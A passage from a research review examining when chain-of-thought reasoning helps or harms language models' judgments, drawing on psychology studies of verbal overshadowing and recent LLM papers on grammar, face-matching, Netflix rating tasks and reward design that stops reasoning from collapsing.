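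Reasoning still helps most on mathematics, but on other tasks a capable model can gain well over the 0.7 points reported in the older papers. What a model learned to reason about also matters. When Boizard and colleagues used only mathematical training problems, the models trained on reasoning did worse on general open-ended tasks than those trained on the answers alone, by 24 points at the smallest model size and 2 at the largest.

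They also compared models at equal computation, as Sprague and colleagues had asked, and most of reasoning's advantage disappeared. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model while using a fifth of the training computation. Reasoning gave more improvement for the same computation on open-ended questions, whatever the subject. A grader that picks one of two replies, or a classifier that chooses a label, is doing something closer to multiple choice.

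Other recent studies find gains on questions with no formal system behind them:

- *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports that thinking raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on riddles from many cultures by 6.3 points.
- *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that, despite its title, turning thinking on made most models more accurate on factual questions, especially ones that combine several facts.
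- In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), models sorted astronomical observations into five classes. Among the models that benefited from thinking, the strongest benefited most, much as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had on soft reasoning.

These results undermine the stronger claim that reasoning helps *only* with mathematics and logic. But all three tasks have right answers, so the results are weak evidence about subjective judgment.

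*Task Complexity Matters* (2026) tested reasoning on text classification. Turning thinking on improved the labelling of fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons, while results on Amazon reviews were mixed. The study also pooled these results with comparisons between ordinary models and versions trained to reason. In the pooled results, reasoning raised the average F1 score by 2.0 points on emotions and lowered it by 3.6 on Amazon reviews and 4.8 on IMDB film reviews, though the film-review results varied widely. These effects are small compared with those in mathematics, as Sprague and colleagues would expect, but reasoning helped on some text classification tasks and hurt on others.

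Results for other kinds of judgment are also uneven. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that reasoning models do not consistently beat their non-reasoning counterparts at working out what people believe or want. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) finds that thinking helps graders most on reasoning problems and difficult chat, and little on ordinary chat.

Comparing separate models can confuse the effect of reasoning with differences between model generations. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) retracts an earlier conclusion that reasoning makes models worse at emotional support. That conclusion came from comparing o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, with stronger chat models from the next generation. When OpenAI's o1 was compared with a chat model closer to it in age, o1 scored higher on all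 nine measures.

The planning-and-execution account can explain why reasoning often adds little to a judgment, since there is little to execute. It explains less well why reasoning sometimes makes judgments worse. If the extra steps simply had no effect, Qwen 2 7B's replies on BiGGen Bench and the labels on film reviews should have stayed about as good as they were without them. To account for those results, the view would have to include some way for written reasoning to spoil an answer that the model would otherwise have got right.

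## The view that putting a judgment into words can damage it

In some psychology experiments, people who put their thinking into words did worse than people who did not. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adapts six of these experiments for language models. Its rule of thumb is that if verbal thinking makes people worse at a task for a reason that would also apply to a model, a chain of thought may make the model worse too.

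Researchers have offered two explanations for the harm. One is that words cannot express all the information the judgment needs. A description of a face, for instance, leaves out much of what makes the face recognizable. The other is that people explaining a judgment rely on criteria that are easy to state, whether or not those criteria matter. Good instructions could correct the choice of criteria, but they could not supply information that words cannot express.

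### Jams and posters

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students tasted five jams, then half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for the students who had not analyzed the jams and 0.11 for those who had, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

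In a second experiment, Wilson and Schooler had 243 students choose college courses. They asked some to analyze their reasons and others to rate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Rating all the attributes seems to have made students distinguish less sharply between the courses. Graders such as RM-R1 also work through lists of criteria, which could harm their judgments too, though a model may not respond to a list as a student does.

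The jam study is widely repeated despite its small sample, and The MIT Press Reader raises another problem with it. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have mixed up or forgotten the tastes. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but that group was too small to support a firm conclusion.

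It is also unclear why students should agree with experts about jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues concede this point about the earlier work in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), and they use a better standard, which is whether people remain happy with what they chose. They showed 43 women five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. While the experimenter was out of the room, each woman then chose a poster to take home.

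Of the 21 women who had not analyzed the posters, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. When another experimenter telephoned about three weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters, scoring −0.26 on a combined scale where 0 is average, compared with 0.26 for the others.

Wilson and colleagues explain this with the example of someone who likes a Monet at first sight. Asked to explain their reaction, the person may find it easiest to say that some of the colors are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. The person then adopts the opinion those reasons imply, but the original liking returns over the following weeks. This example applies the explanation from poor criteria to a matter of taste. The evidence for it is still one small experiment with a narrow group of people.

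### Describing a bank robber

In the best-known study in this line of research, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a short video of a bank robbery. After 20 minutes on another task, some participants spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face while others did something unrelated. All of them then tried to pick out the robber from eight faces that fit much the same description. Of those who had written a description, 38% chose correctly, compared with 64% of the others. Psychologists call this effect *verbal overshadowing*.

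Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories, with plans registered in advance. The first protocol mistakenly put the description right after the video and the 20-minute break after that. A participating laboratory noticed the error, and the organizers added a second round in the original order before analyzing the first.

| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Drop in correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
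|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, break, lineup | 31 | 4.0 points | 0.9 to 7.2 |
| Video, break, description, lineup | 22 | 16.3 points | 12.1 to 20.5 |

All 22 laboratories found a drop when they used the original order, so the effect is real. Its size depends heavily on timing, but the mistake changed two delays at once, so it is unclear which one matters. A model writes its chain of thought immediately before its answer, which resembles the order that produced the larger drop.

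Psychologists are less sure what the description does. In both rounds, when people who had described the robber made a mistake, they more often answered "not present" and less often picked an innocent face. Alogna and colleagues say that describing a face may distort the memory of it, or may only make people less willing to choose. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The effects of verbal descriptions on performance in lineups and showups*, point out that the robber was in every lineup in both the original study and the replications, so refusing to choose was always an error. In a lineup without the robber, the same caution would have made people more likely to answer correctly.

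### Hidden rules, exceptions and unconscious thought

For the artificial grammar tasks, Liu and colleagues rely on Fallshore and Schooler (1993), who found that verbalizing made people less accurate. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed, since only some studies find that telling people to look for rules harms their performance.

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) studied categories with exceptions. People learned to sort vehicles into two groups, with feedback after every guess. One feature usually predicted the group, but each vehicle also had its own color, so people could instead memorize which color went with which group. Those who had to explain the groupings learned more slowly and made more errors, because they kept trying to make the general rule work. Lombrozo also co-wrote *Mind Your Step (by Step)*.

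Dijksterhuis (2004) argued that people make complex choices better when they stop thinking about them. His participants saw 48 statements about four apartments, with each statement shown for four seconds. They then either thought about the choice or did a distracting task, and the distracted group chose better. In a later study, 60% of distracted people picked the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated, which is the rate expected from guessing.

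Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tried to reproduce the effect under the conditions that its supporters considered most favorable. They had 399 students make one choice after deliberating and another after three minutes of word puzzles. The students chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the puzzles, a difference that could be due to chance. For first choices alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%.

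They also combined 61 results from published experiments. Forty-five showed no significant difference, 12 favored distraction and 4 favored deliberation. The results favoring distraction came from small studies. Distraction's average advantage was 0.15 standard deviations, which fell to 0.018 after a correction for unpublished results. Acker's earlier analysis of 17 experiments, *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, had found little evidence for the effect.

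Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that people make up their minds while still reading the information. Students who could set their own pace deliberated for only 23 seconds on average, and they may have spent that time finding support for a choice they had already made. Even if this explanation is wrong, the claim that distraction improves complex choices has no reliable support, so it should not count as evidence that thinking harms judgment.

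### A grammar item worked through

In the model experiments, Liu and colleagues compared direct answers with prompted chains of thought. For the grammar and face tasks, they allowed up to 1,000 tokens for reasoning but limited direct answers to 10, which left almost no room for visible reasoning.

The grammar task used 100 hidden grammars. For each one, the model saw 15 valid strings and then judged 44 new ones, half of them valid, with one question per string. To make the invalid strings, Liu and colleagues changed one letter in a valid string. Here are the 15 examples from one grammar, sorted by length:

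| Length | Valid strings |
|---|---|
| Five letters | DGBDC, DGQQR, DZZGR, FDXDC |
| Six letters | DGQQUC, DGUMQR, FDMQQR, FDMUMR, FDQXDC |
| Seven letters | DGUMQQR, DGUMUMR, DZGBDMR, FDMQUQC, FDMUXDC, FDQMUMR |

The new string, DGBDQC, is valid. It matches the example DGBDC except for an added Q after the second D. FDXDC and FDQXDC also differ only by a Q after a D, which suggests that the grammar allows a Q there. Every adjacent pair of letters in the new string also appears somewhere in the examples.

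GPT-4o began its chain of thought with the claim that all the examples had seven letters, although nine of the 15 are shorter. It then listed the letters allowed in each position and found every letter of DGBDQC acceptable, but rejected the string for having only six letters. Length could not have helped on any question, because changing one letter doesn't change a string's length.

The reasoning chain contained a miscount and a useless rule, and a correct argument for the right answer fits in two sentences. This is evidence against the idea that the information could not be put into words, at least for this string. The failure may also have a cause with no human parallel. A single token often contains several letters, which may make it hard for a model to write an accurate letter-by-letter analysis.

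Better advice helped only a little. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for pairs of adjacent letters, a sensible method for these grammars, its accuracy reached 68.4%, still far below what it achieved without reasoning.

### Large losses for one model, small ones for most

These are the results on all 4,400 grammar questions, where guessing would score 50%:

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change |
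|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | −23.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | −6.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | −8.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% | −2.0 |

Seven of the eight models did worse with reasoning, but only GPT-4o was good at the task without it, and its loss was more than twice as large as any other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly, by as much as Llama 3 8B declined. Liu and colleagues respond that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below Claude 3 Opus's direct answers both with and without reasoning. This is true, but it does not show that reasoning hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

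In the paper's most quoted result, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 57.7% on a sample of 440 questions, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same questions when answering directly. Liu and colleagues could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so the 36.3-point gap is between two different models and could partly reflect other differences in their training.

Another of their experiments suggests that reasoning accounts for most of the gap. They tested GPT-4o with a chain of thought on what appear to be the same 440 questions, and it scored 62.5%, which is 31.5 points lower than it scored without one. With *tree of thought*, in which the model writes several lines of reasoning and votes for the best, it scored only slightly higher, at 64.6%.

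The loss persisted with simpler grammars. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.6% on grammars with five states instead of the usual six, and from 83.7% to 66.5% with four. With three states, every answer was correct in both conditions.

### Matching faces

For the face task, Liu and colleagues used an image generator to make 500 problems. The model saw one face and had to pick the same person's face from five others. All six faces in a problem fit one description of race, gender, age group, eye color, and hair length, color and type.

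All six vision models scored lower with a chain of thought:

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% |

The results from the two InternVL2 models are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Both scored below the 20% expected from guessing, because weaker models often answered that all the images showed the same person. The other four models give better evidence, and the strongest of them lost only three points.

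On a conference poster, Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to the difference between seeing and describing. Recognizing a face depends on how its parts are arranged, but people usually describe the parts one by one. One of GPT-4o's failures fits this explanation. In its reasoning, the model proposed comparing hairstyles and clothing, then matched two pictures by ear shape and hairstyle and chose the wrong person. Hair was a poor clue because the faces had the same kind of hair by design.

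A second experiment fits poorly with the explanation that descriptions could not distinguish the faces. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 problems in which the faces had different descriptions, so words could tell many of them apart. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy from 61% to 32%, a loss of 29 points, compared with about 13 in the first experiment. The loss should have shrunk if the explanation were right, so something else must have gone wrong in at least some of the answers.

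To rule out the possibility that reasoning makes a model lose track of which image is which, Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o just two faces and asked whether they were the same person. Accuracy was 72% without reasoning and 62% with it. The test had only 100 problems, so the difference is suggestive at best.

The comparison with the bank robbery experiment is also inexact. The human participants had to remember a face they could no longer see, and describing it may have distorted their memory. The models still had the first picture in their input when they answered. Greater caution also cannot explain why the models did worse, because the question offered no "not present" option.

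Once a model has written a description of an image, its answer may depend more on the description and less on the image. Accuracy scores cannot show whether this happens. A researcher could test it by changing the image after the model has written the description and checking whether the answer changes too.

The result may also depend on how Liu and colleagues made the images. The generator produced each matching pair in a single picture and made the wrong answers separately by editing one of the pair. The matching images may therefore share details of lighting or texture that a model can use without recognizing the face. If so, reasoning about facial features would distract the model from a clue that real photographs might not contain.

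### Learning labels that break the rule

The vehicle task produced the clearest evidence about criteria. Liu and colleagues made 240 lists of ten vehicles, each in Class A or Class B. A descriptive feature, such as driving on glaciers or in jungles, matched the class for 80% of the vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique license plate. The researchers told the model the right class after every guess and kept the whole history in its input. From the second pass through a list onwards, the model could get every answer right by finding the same plate earlier in its input.

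Answering directly, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through a list to get all ten right. With a chain of thought it needed 12.5, or 331% more, and it often failed to finish within the limit of 15. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 passes to 6.4, and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5. Reasoning therefore harmed Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this task, though it had not on the grammars.

With reasoning, GPT-4o leveled off at about eight correct answers out of ten, which was the number of vehicles that followed the general rule. Reasoning had helped on the first pass, when GPT-4o had not yet seen any of the plates and the rule was the best available guide. It did harm later because GPT-4o kept relying on the rule once the answers were available.

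Liu and colleagues then told GPT-4o to focus on the license plate, and with reasoning it learned the full list in 11 of 30 trials. When they told it instead to check first whether it had seen the same plate before, it succeeded in 14 of 15, in an average of 3.6 passes. With both instructions together, it got everything right on the second pass in every trial, whether or not it reasoned.

Here the harm came from the choice of criterion. License plates are easy to put into words, and the loss disappeared once the model reasoned about the right criterion. But people who knew the answer wrote the instructions that pointed the model to it. When Liu and colleagues simplified the useful feature by replacing the plates with a code of 0 or 1 that always matched the class, reasoning still failed in 29 of 30 trials, this time with a limit of seven passes. GPT-4o did not reliably find the right criterion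 for itself, even when it was easy to state.

### Three tasks without consistent harm

On the other three tasks, reasoning had mixed effects or no detectable effect. The table gives accuracy without and with a chain of thought, in percent. Guessing would score 50% on the logic task and 25% on the others.

| Model | Logical inconsistency | Tilted cups | Apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.2 → 93.9 | 38 → 40 | 80 → 87 |
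| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2 → 67.5 | 42 → 38 | 81 → 95 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62.7 → 58.8 | 42 → 38 | 72 → 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.2 → 68.2 | 35 → 36 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 → 81.6 | not tested | 43 → 20 |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | not tested | 39 → 31 | not tested |

The logic task is to judge whether two statements can both be true. "If it rains, the street is always wet" is consistent with "the street is not wet", but not with "it is raining and the street is not wet". In a study by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012), people who first explained how an inconsistent pair could both be true became worse at noticing the inconsistency. Those people had no training in logic, whereas models are trained on a great deal of it, and Liu and colleagues think this is why GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B improved so much with step-by-step reasoning.

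The table shows results for one of three sets of sentences, and results for the other two were broadly similar. Claude 3 Opus lost accuracy on all three sets and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two. Liu and colleagues suggest that these losses may resemble those seen in people. But the gains elsewhere were much larger, and GPT-4o's accuracy had been close to chance when it answered directly.

In the cup task, the solver sees two cups of different shapes, one containing water. They must work out how much water the other cup needs so that the water reaches both rims at the same angle when the cups tilt. People do better when they imagine tilting the cups than when they think in words. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have no experience of movement, so they have no good intuition for reasoning to disrupt. The models' low scores fit that explanation. But the task had only 100 problems, too few to detect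 a small effect, and none of the changes in score was statistically significant.

The apartment task is an enlarged version of Dijksterhuis's experiment, with 80 statements about each of four apartments. The table covers the sets with the clearest winner. In the sets with the narrowest margins, reasoning still raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 50% to 62% and Claude 3 Opus's from 35% to 50%, while GPT-4o's fell from 47% to 45%. Llama 3.1 70B often gave no answer after reasoning, so the sharp drop in its score does not show bad judgment.

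Liu and colleagues attribute the models' gains to memory, since people saw each statement for a few seconds while the models could return to all of them. Memory probably explains part of the gains, but the human effect they were trying to reproduce has failed to replicate. Deliberation may never have harmed people's choices in this task, in which case the models' results are not an exception to the human pattern.

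Liu and colleagues' definition of the best apartment also favored reasoning. GPT-4o had rated how each statement would affect an average tenant's impression, from −5 to 5, and the best apartment was the one with the highest average. Liu and colleagues read the chains of thought and found that the models added up the importance of the features. The choice had become a calculation, and Sprague and colleagues would expect reasoning to help with that.

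They also consider a less interesting explanation for the mixed results, which is that they may have removed whatever made deliberation harmful to people when they adapted the three experiments for models. For example, a model might do worse after deliberating if it had to store the apartment statements in a limited memory.

### How well the human results predict the models'

Reasoning caused clear harm in three of the six tasks. To check whether that could be due to chance, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 individual results with 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues. They drew 50 of those comparisons at random, 100,000 times. No draw had a larger average loss than their own 50 results, and only 11 draws had at least as many losses.

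That test overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the 50 results as independent. They come from only six tasks, and different models tend to get similar results on the same task. The comparison does show that psychology experiments are a good place to look for large failures, which standard benchmarks seldom reveal.

The rule of thumb is less reliable for predicting results on a new task. Liu and colleagues expected harm to be less likely in the logic, cup and apartment tasks because the human weaknesses behind them seemed not to apply to models. But such predictions require knowing why people fail, and psychologists still disagree about that even for faces. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may not show losses of the same size.

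### From right answers to taste

None of the three tasks where chain of thought did harm involves a subjective judgment. Each has a correct answer about whether a string fits the grammar, whether two pictures show the same person, or which class a vehicle belongs to. The grammar and face tasks come closest to tacit judgment, while the vehicle task only requires looking up an earlier answer. The results show that a chain of thought can make a model perform worse, which the planning-and-execution account did not explain, but they do not show that this happens with subjective judgments such as judging a poem.

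The human evidence on taste comes from the studies of jams and posters, and it does not transfer easily to models. The women in the poster study had a first reaction of their own, and Wilson and colleagues could later ask whether they were still happy with their choice. When a model judges a poem for other people, the standard is instead how those people respond to the poem. The model's direct answer may match their responses better than its answer after reasoning, but only a comparison with actual readers could establish that.

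This view is also harder to apply to moral judgments. Wilson and colleagues allow that opinions people form after thinking about their reasons might be better informed and less impulsive. That matters little when choosing a poster, but many people would want such opinions on a moral question. So if reasoning moves a model away from people's first reactions, it has not necessarily made the model's moral judgment worse.

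The view can be tested, because it predicts that reasoning does more harm to judgments people find hard to explain. According to Liu and colleagues, verbal overshadowing does not occur with material that is easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement. Wilson and colleagues cite a study in which giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot. Reasoning should therefore do little harm when a model judges whether a reply is helpful, because people can say fairly well what they want. It should do more harm when the model judges something like whether a joke is funny, because the reasons people can give are a poor guide to what they like.

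## The view that the fault lies in the kind and amount of reasoning

Reasoning might also harm judgments because models learned to reason on the wrong material, namely mathematics and code. Training on these subjects rewards applying exact rules and making long chains of deductions, and a model may then approach a question about tone or offensiveness in the same way. On this view, reasoning can still improve a judgment, but the model needs a different style of reasoning and often less of it. Better training should therefore solve the problem, whereas it could not if putting a judgment into words were harmful in itself.

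### Four rating tasks at Netflix

*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (Dong, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four yes/no tasks from Netflix. In the two sensitivity tasks, models judged whether a user's query violates the company's guidelines and whether a generated reply complies with them. In the two quality tasks, they judged whether the text of a reply addresses the query and whether the title it recommends does. Human annotators labeled the examples using the company's rubrics.

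They tested two unnamed commercial models on the tasks, a general-purpose model that answered either directly or after explicit reasoning, and a reasoning model run at low and high effort. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over five runs.

| Task | General model, direct | General model, explicit reasoning | Reasoning model, low effort | Reasoning model, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.895 | 0.874 |
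| Reply sensitivity | 0.622 | 0.619 | 0.564 | 0.580 |
| Text quality | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.863 |
| Title quality | 0.513 | 0.520 | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The general model's direct answers scored highest on three tasks, but explicit reasoning never lowered its score by more than 0.016. Scores varied by a little under 0.01 between repeated runs, and a different set of test items might have shifted them further. On title quality, no model did much better than random guessing, which would score about 0.5 if the two labels were equally common.

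The reasoning model trailed the general model by more, up to 0.058 on reply sensitivity, but the two may differ in many ways besides reasoning. Raising the reasoning model's effort setting is a cleaner test of whether it reasons too much. High effort lowered its score by about 0.02 on two tasks, raised it by 0.016 on another and made no real difference on title quality.

Dong and colleagues found a larger gap when they sampled eight answers per item on reply sensitivity and took the majority verdict. The general model scored 0.690 with direct answers and 0.574 with explicit reasoning. They suggest that voting reinforces unhelpful reasoning, which could happen if most of the samples contain the same bad argument. They report this test for only one task.

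### The evidence for a mathematical habit

To explain these results, Dong and colleagues propose a *reasoning mismatch*, in which models that are strong at mathematics apply a rigid, proof-like style to questions it does not suit. Their main evidence comes from comparing two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which is stronger at mathematics. They tested both with and without reasoning, then trained both with RLVR, using the human labels as the answer key.

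| Task | Mistral: direct → reasoning → trained | Qwen: direct → reasoning → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | 0.707 → 0.724 → 0.765 | 0.748 → 0.805 → 0.749 |
| Reply sensitivity | 0.555 → 0.646 → 0.672 | 0.561 → 0.520 → 0.493 |
| Text quality | 0.402 → 0.465 → 0.490 | 0.458 → 0.512 → 0.558 |
| Title quality | 0.505 → 0.518 → 0.535 | 0.544 → 0.539 → 0.519 |

Mistral improved at every stage on every task. Reasoning helped Qwen on two tasks and hurt it on two others, and training then made it worse on three.

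This supports the theory only weakly, because the two models come from different companies and differ in much more than mathematical skill. Some results also count against it. On query sensitivity, Qwen gained 0.057 from reasoning and Mistral only 0.017. On text quality, training raised Qwen's score by 0.046, more than it raised Mistral's, although a mathematical habit should have interfered there too.

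A better test would start from one model and vary only what it learns to reason about. Boizard and colleagues came closer to this, and found that reasoning learned from mathematics alone hurt performance on general open-ended tasks.

### How training can shorten reasoning

Dong and colleagues call what happened to Qwen during training *reasoning collapse*. It works roughly like this:

1. For each item, the model writes eight replies. As in J1's training, the reward depends only on the verdict, and replies that score above the group's average become more likely.
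2. In mathematics, replies that skip steps are usually wrong, so training favors longer ones. On a yes/no judgment, a quick guess may be right at least as often as a reasoned answer, so the long replies lose that advantage.
3. As short replies take over, the model writes fewer long ones and has fewer chances to learn what useful reasoning about the task would look like.

Qwen's replies shortened sharply after about 70 of the 400 training steps. On query sensitivity, they fell from about 300 tokens to about 170. That is still enough for several sentences of reasoning, although Dong and colleagues describe the drop as a collapse toward zero.

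After training, Qwen scored 0.749 on that task, almost the same as with direct answers (0.748). This fits the idea that it had gone back to judging by first impression. The size of the drop is still puzzling, because Dong and colleagues report the version of the model that did best on validation data, and a version saved before the collapse should have scored close to 0.805.

They also say that a guess earns the same reward as a reasoned answer while using a fraction of the tokens. But the reward does not penalize length, so equal rewards for short and long replies would not by themselves make replies shorter. The training algorithm can still favor short correct replies, because it divides each reply's influence by its length. Training with a variant that omits this division left Qwen's accuracy at 0.758, so the division does not explain most of the loss.

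Other researchers have seen the same collapse. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) rewarded moderation models at Meta only for correct labels, and the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a collapse outside subjective judgment, where replies shrank almost to nothing as a model learned to answer questions about audio. The collapse therefore more likely comes from rewarding only the verdict on questions where a short answer does well.

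### A length bonus for correct answers only

To stop the collapse, Dong and colleagues changed the reward. If L is the number of tokens in the reply, the new reward is:

- 0 for a wrong verdict
- 1 + 0.0002 × L for a right verdict in fewer than 1,000 tokens
- 1 for a right verdict in 1,000 tokens or more

A correct verdict receives a reward of 1.06 after 300 tokens and 1.18 after 900. The length bonus disappears at 1,000 tokens, so the model has no incentive to continue indefinitely. The paper compares this reward with two simpler ones, again using Qwen.

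| Reward | Query sensitivity | Length | Title quality | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.805 | 300 | 0.539 | 280 |
| Verdict only | 0.749 | 170 | 0.519 | 150 |
| Verdict, plus an unlimited length bonus | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 | 8,192 |
| Verdict, minus a penalty below 1,000 tokens | 0.760 | 990 | 0.525 | 950 |
| Verdict, plus a length bonus if correct | **0.851** | 980 | **0.572** | 960 |

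With the unlimited bonus, the model wrote repetitive nonsense until it reached the maximum length. With the penalty, it wrote coherent filler and then guessed. The last two rewards produced replies of nearly the same length, but their query sensitivity scores differ by 0.091, so length alone cannot explain the gain.

The new reward still does not measure the quality of the reasoning. If all eight replies to an item are right, the longer ones under 1,000 tokens score above average, and training favors them even if the extra text is padding.

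Dong and colleagues also don't report a score for a direct-answer model trained on the human labels. The model that scored 0.851 had trained on those labels, while the direct answers that scored 0.748 came from a model that had not. They say that the model improves faster in training when it does not reason, so a trained direct-answer model might have come close to 0.851. They tested the new reward on only two tasks, leaving out reply sensitivity, where reasoning had hurt Qwen most.

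The kind of reasoning may matter more than the amount. Liu and colleagues at Meta found that rewarding the length of the reasoning raised one model's F1 from 0.47 to 0.54 but left another at 0.49. When they added a reward from a grader that checked the reasoning against the moderation policy, the two models reached 0.60 and 0.61, though the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap.

### Verdicts from 1,500 personas

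Dong and colleagues also argue that different judgments need different styles of reasoning. They had the general model play 1,500 characters from a public role-playing dataset. As each character, the model gave reasons and a verdict on the items of one sensitivity task. The characters' scores ranged from 0.416 to 0.792. Dong and colleagues attribute the spread to reasoning style and propose training a model to pick a suitable persona for each question.

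This range compares the best and worst of 1,500 draws, which could differ a good deal by luck alone. Suppose 1,500 equally good judges each rated 200 items, made independent errors and were right 60% of the time on average. The luckiest judge's accuracy would still be more than 20 percentage points higher than the unluckiest's. The personas' errors are probably not independent, so luck may matter less here, but the number of items is not reported. A fair test would be to choose the best persona on one set of items and score it on another.

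It is also unclear whether the best persona beat having no persona. Its sensitivity score of 0.792 is well below the general model's ordinary score on queries (0.901) but well above its score on replies (0.622), and Dong and colleagues do not say which sensitivity task they used. On title quality, the personas' scores clustered around 0.45, below the 0.513 the model got with no persona and no reasoning, so the typical persona probably lowered the model's score.

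A persona can change how strict a judge is as well as how it reasons. Asking the same personas for verdicts without reasons would help separate these effects.

### Formal logic and everyday inference

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that training shapes the kind of reasoning. It compares reasoning models with ordinary models prompted to produce a chain of thought. Both groups reasoned before answering, so the presence of reasoning cannot explain the differences between them.

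They wrote 200 problems that ask whether one statement follows from another. In 120 of these, formal logic and everyday interpretation give different answers. In the standard logic of obligation, for example, a duty to tell the truth implies a duty to tell the truth or lie, which sounds absurd. Conversely, a guest who is told they may have cake or fruit will conclude that cake is allowed, although this does not follow in standard logic.

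The table shows how often each model gave the everyday answer. The two models in each pair share a base model.

| Model | Logically valid, but unacceptable in everyday reasoning | Acceptable in everyday reasoning, but logically invalid |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1, reasoning model | 22.5% | 34.6% |
| OLMo 3.1, ordinary model with chain of thought | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3, reasoning model | 2.5% | 40.0% |
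| Qwen3, ordinary model with chain of thought | 66.7% | 55.4% |

All four models were right at least 95% of the time when logic and everyday interpretation agreed. When the two diverged, the reasoning models tended to follow logic. For example, the Qwen3 reasoning model was asked whether "the Eiffel Tower is not in London" implies that if it were in London, Socrates was born in Greece. It rewrote the conditional in symbols and answered yes, as classical logic requires.

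The preference for formal answers is partly a default that instructions can change. Ozeki and colleagues measure it as the share of formal answers on the 120 problems minus the share of everyday ones. When they told the models to answer as people naturally would, the OLMo reasoning model's score fell from 0.36 to −0.50 and the Qwen3 reasoning model's from 0.45 to −0.52. With the same instruction, the ordinary versions scored −0.37 and −0.65. Two open reasoning models from OpenAI moved only to around zero.

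So some reasoning models can apply everyday interpretation but don't do so by default. That is defensible, since the basic prompt asked only whether one statement "follows from" another. The everyday answers come from the literature on logic and language, and Ozeki and colleagues have not yet checked them against many people's judgments. The practical lesson for someone building a grader is to state the intended standard in the prompt before concluding that reasoning is at fault.

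### Accuracy that rises and then falls

The claim that models reason too much rests on studies of overthinking, which often find that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked several answers to each question by length. One version of DeepSeek-R1 did best with its second-shortest answers on competition problems and its fourth-shortest on school arithmetic. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found the same rise and fall in Qwen3 and OpenAI's open models. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest chain for a mathematics question beat a random one by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average.

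None of this proves that length causes the errors. Reasoning that goes wrong partway through may both run longer and end in a wrong answer, and comparing answers to the same question does not rule that out.

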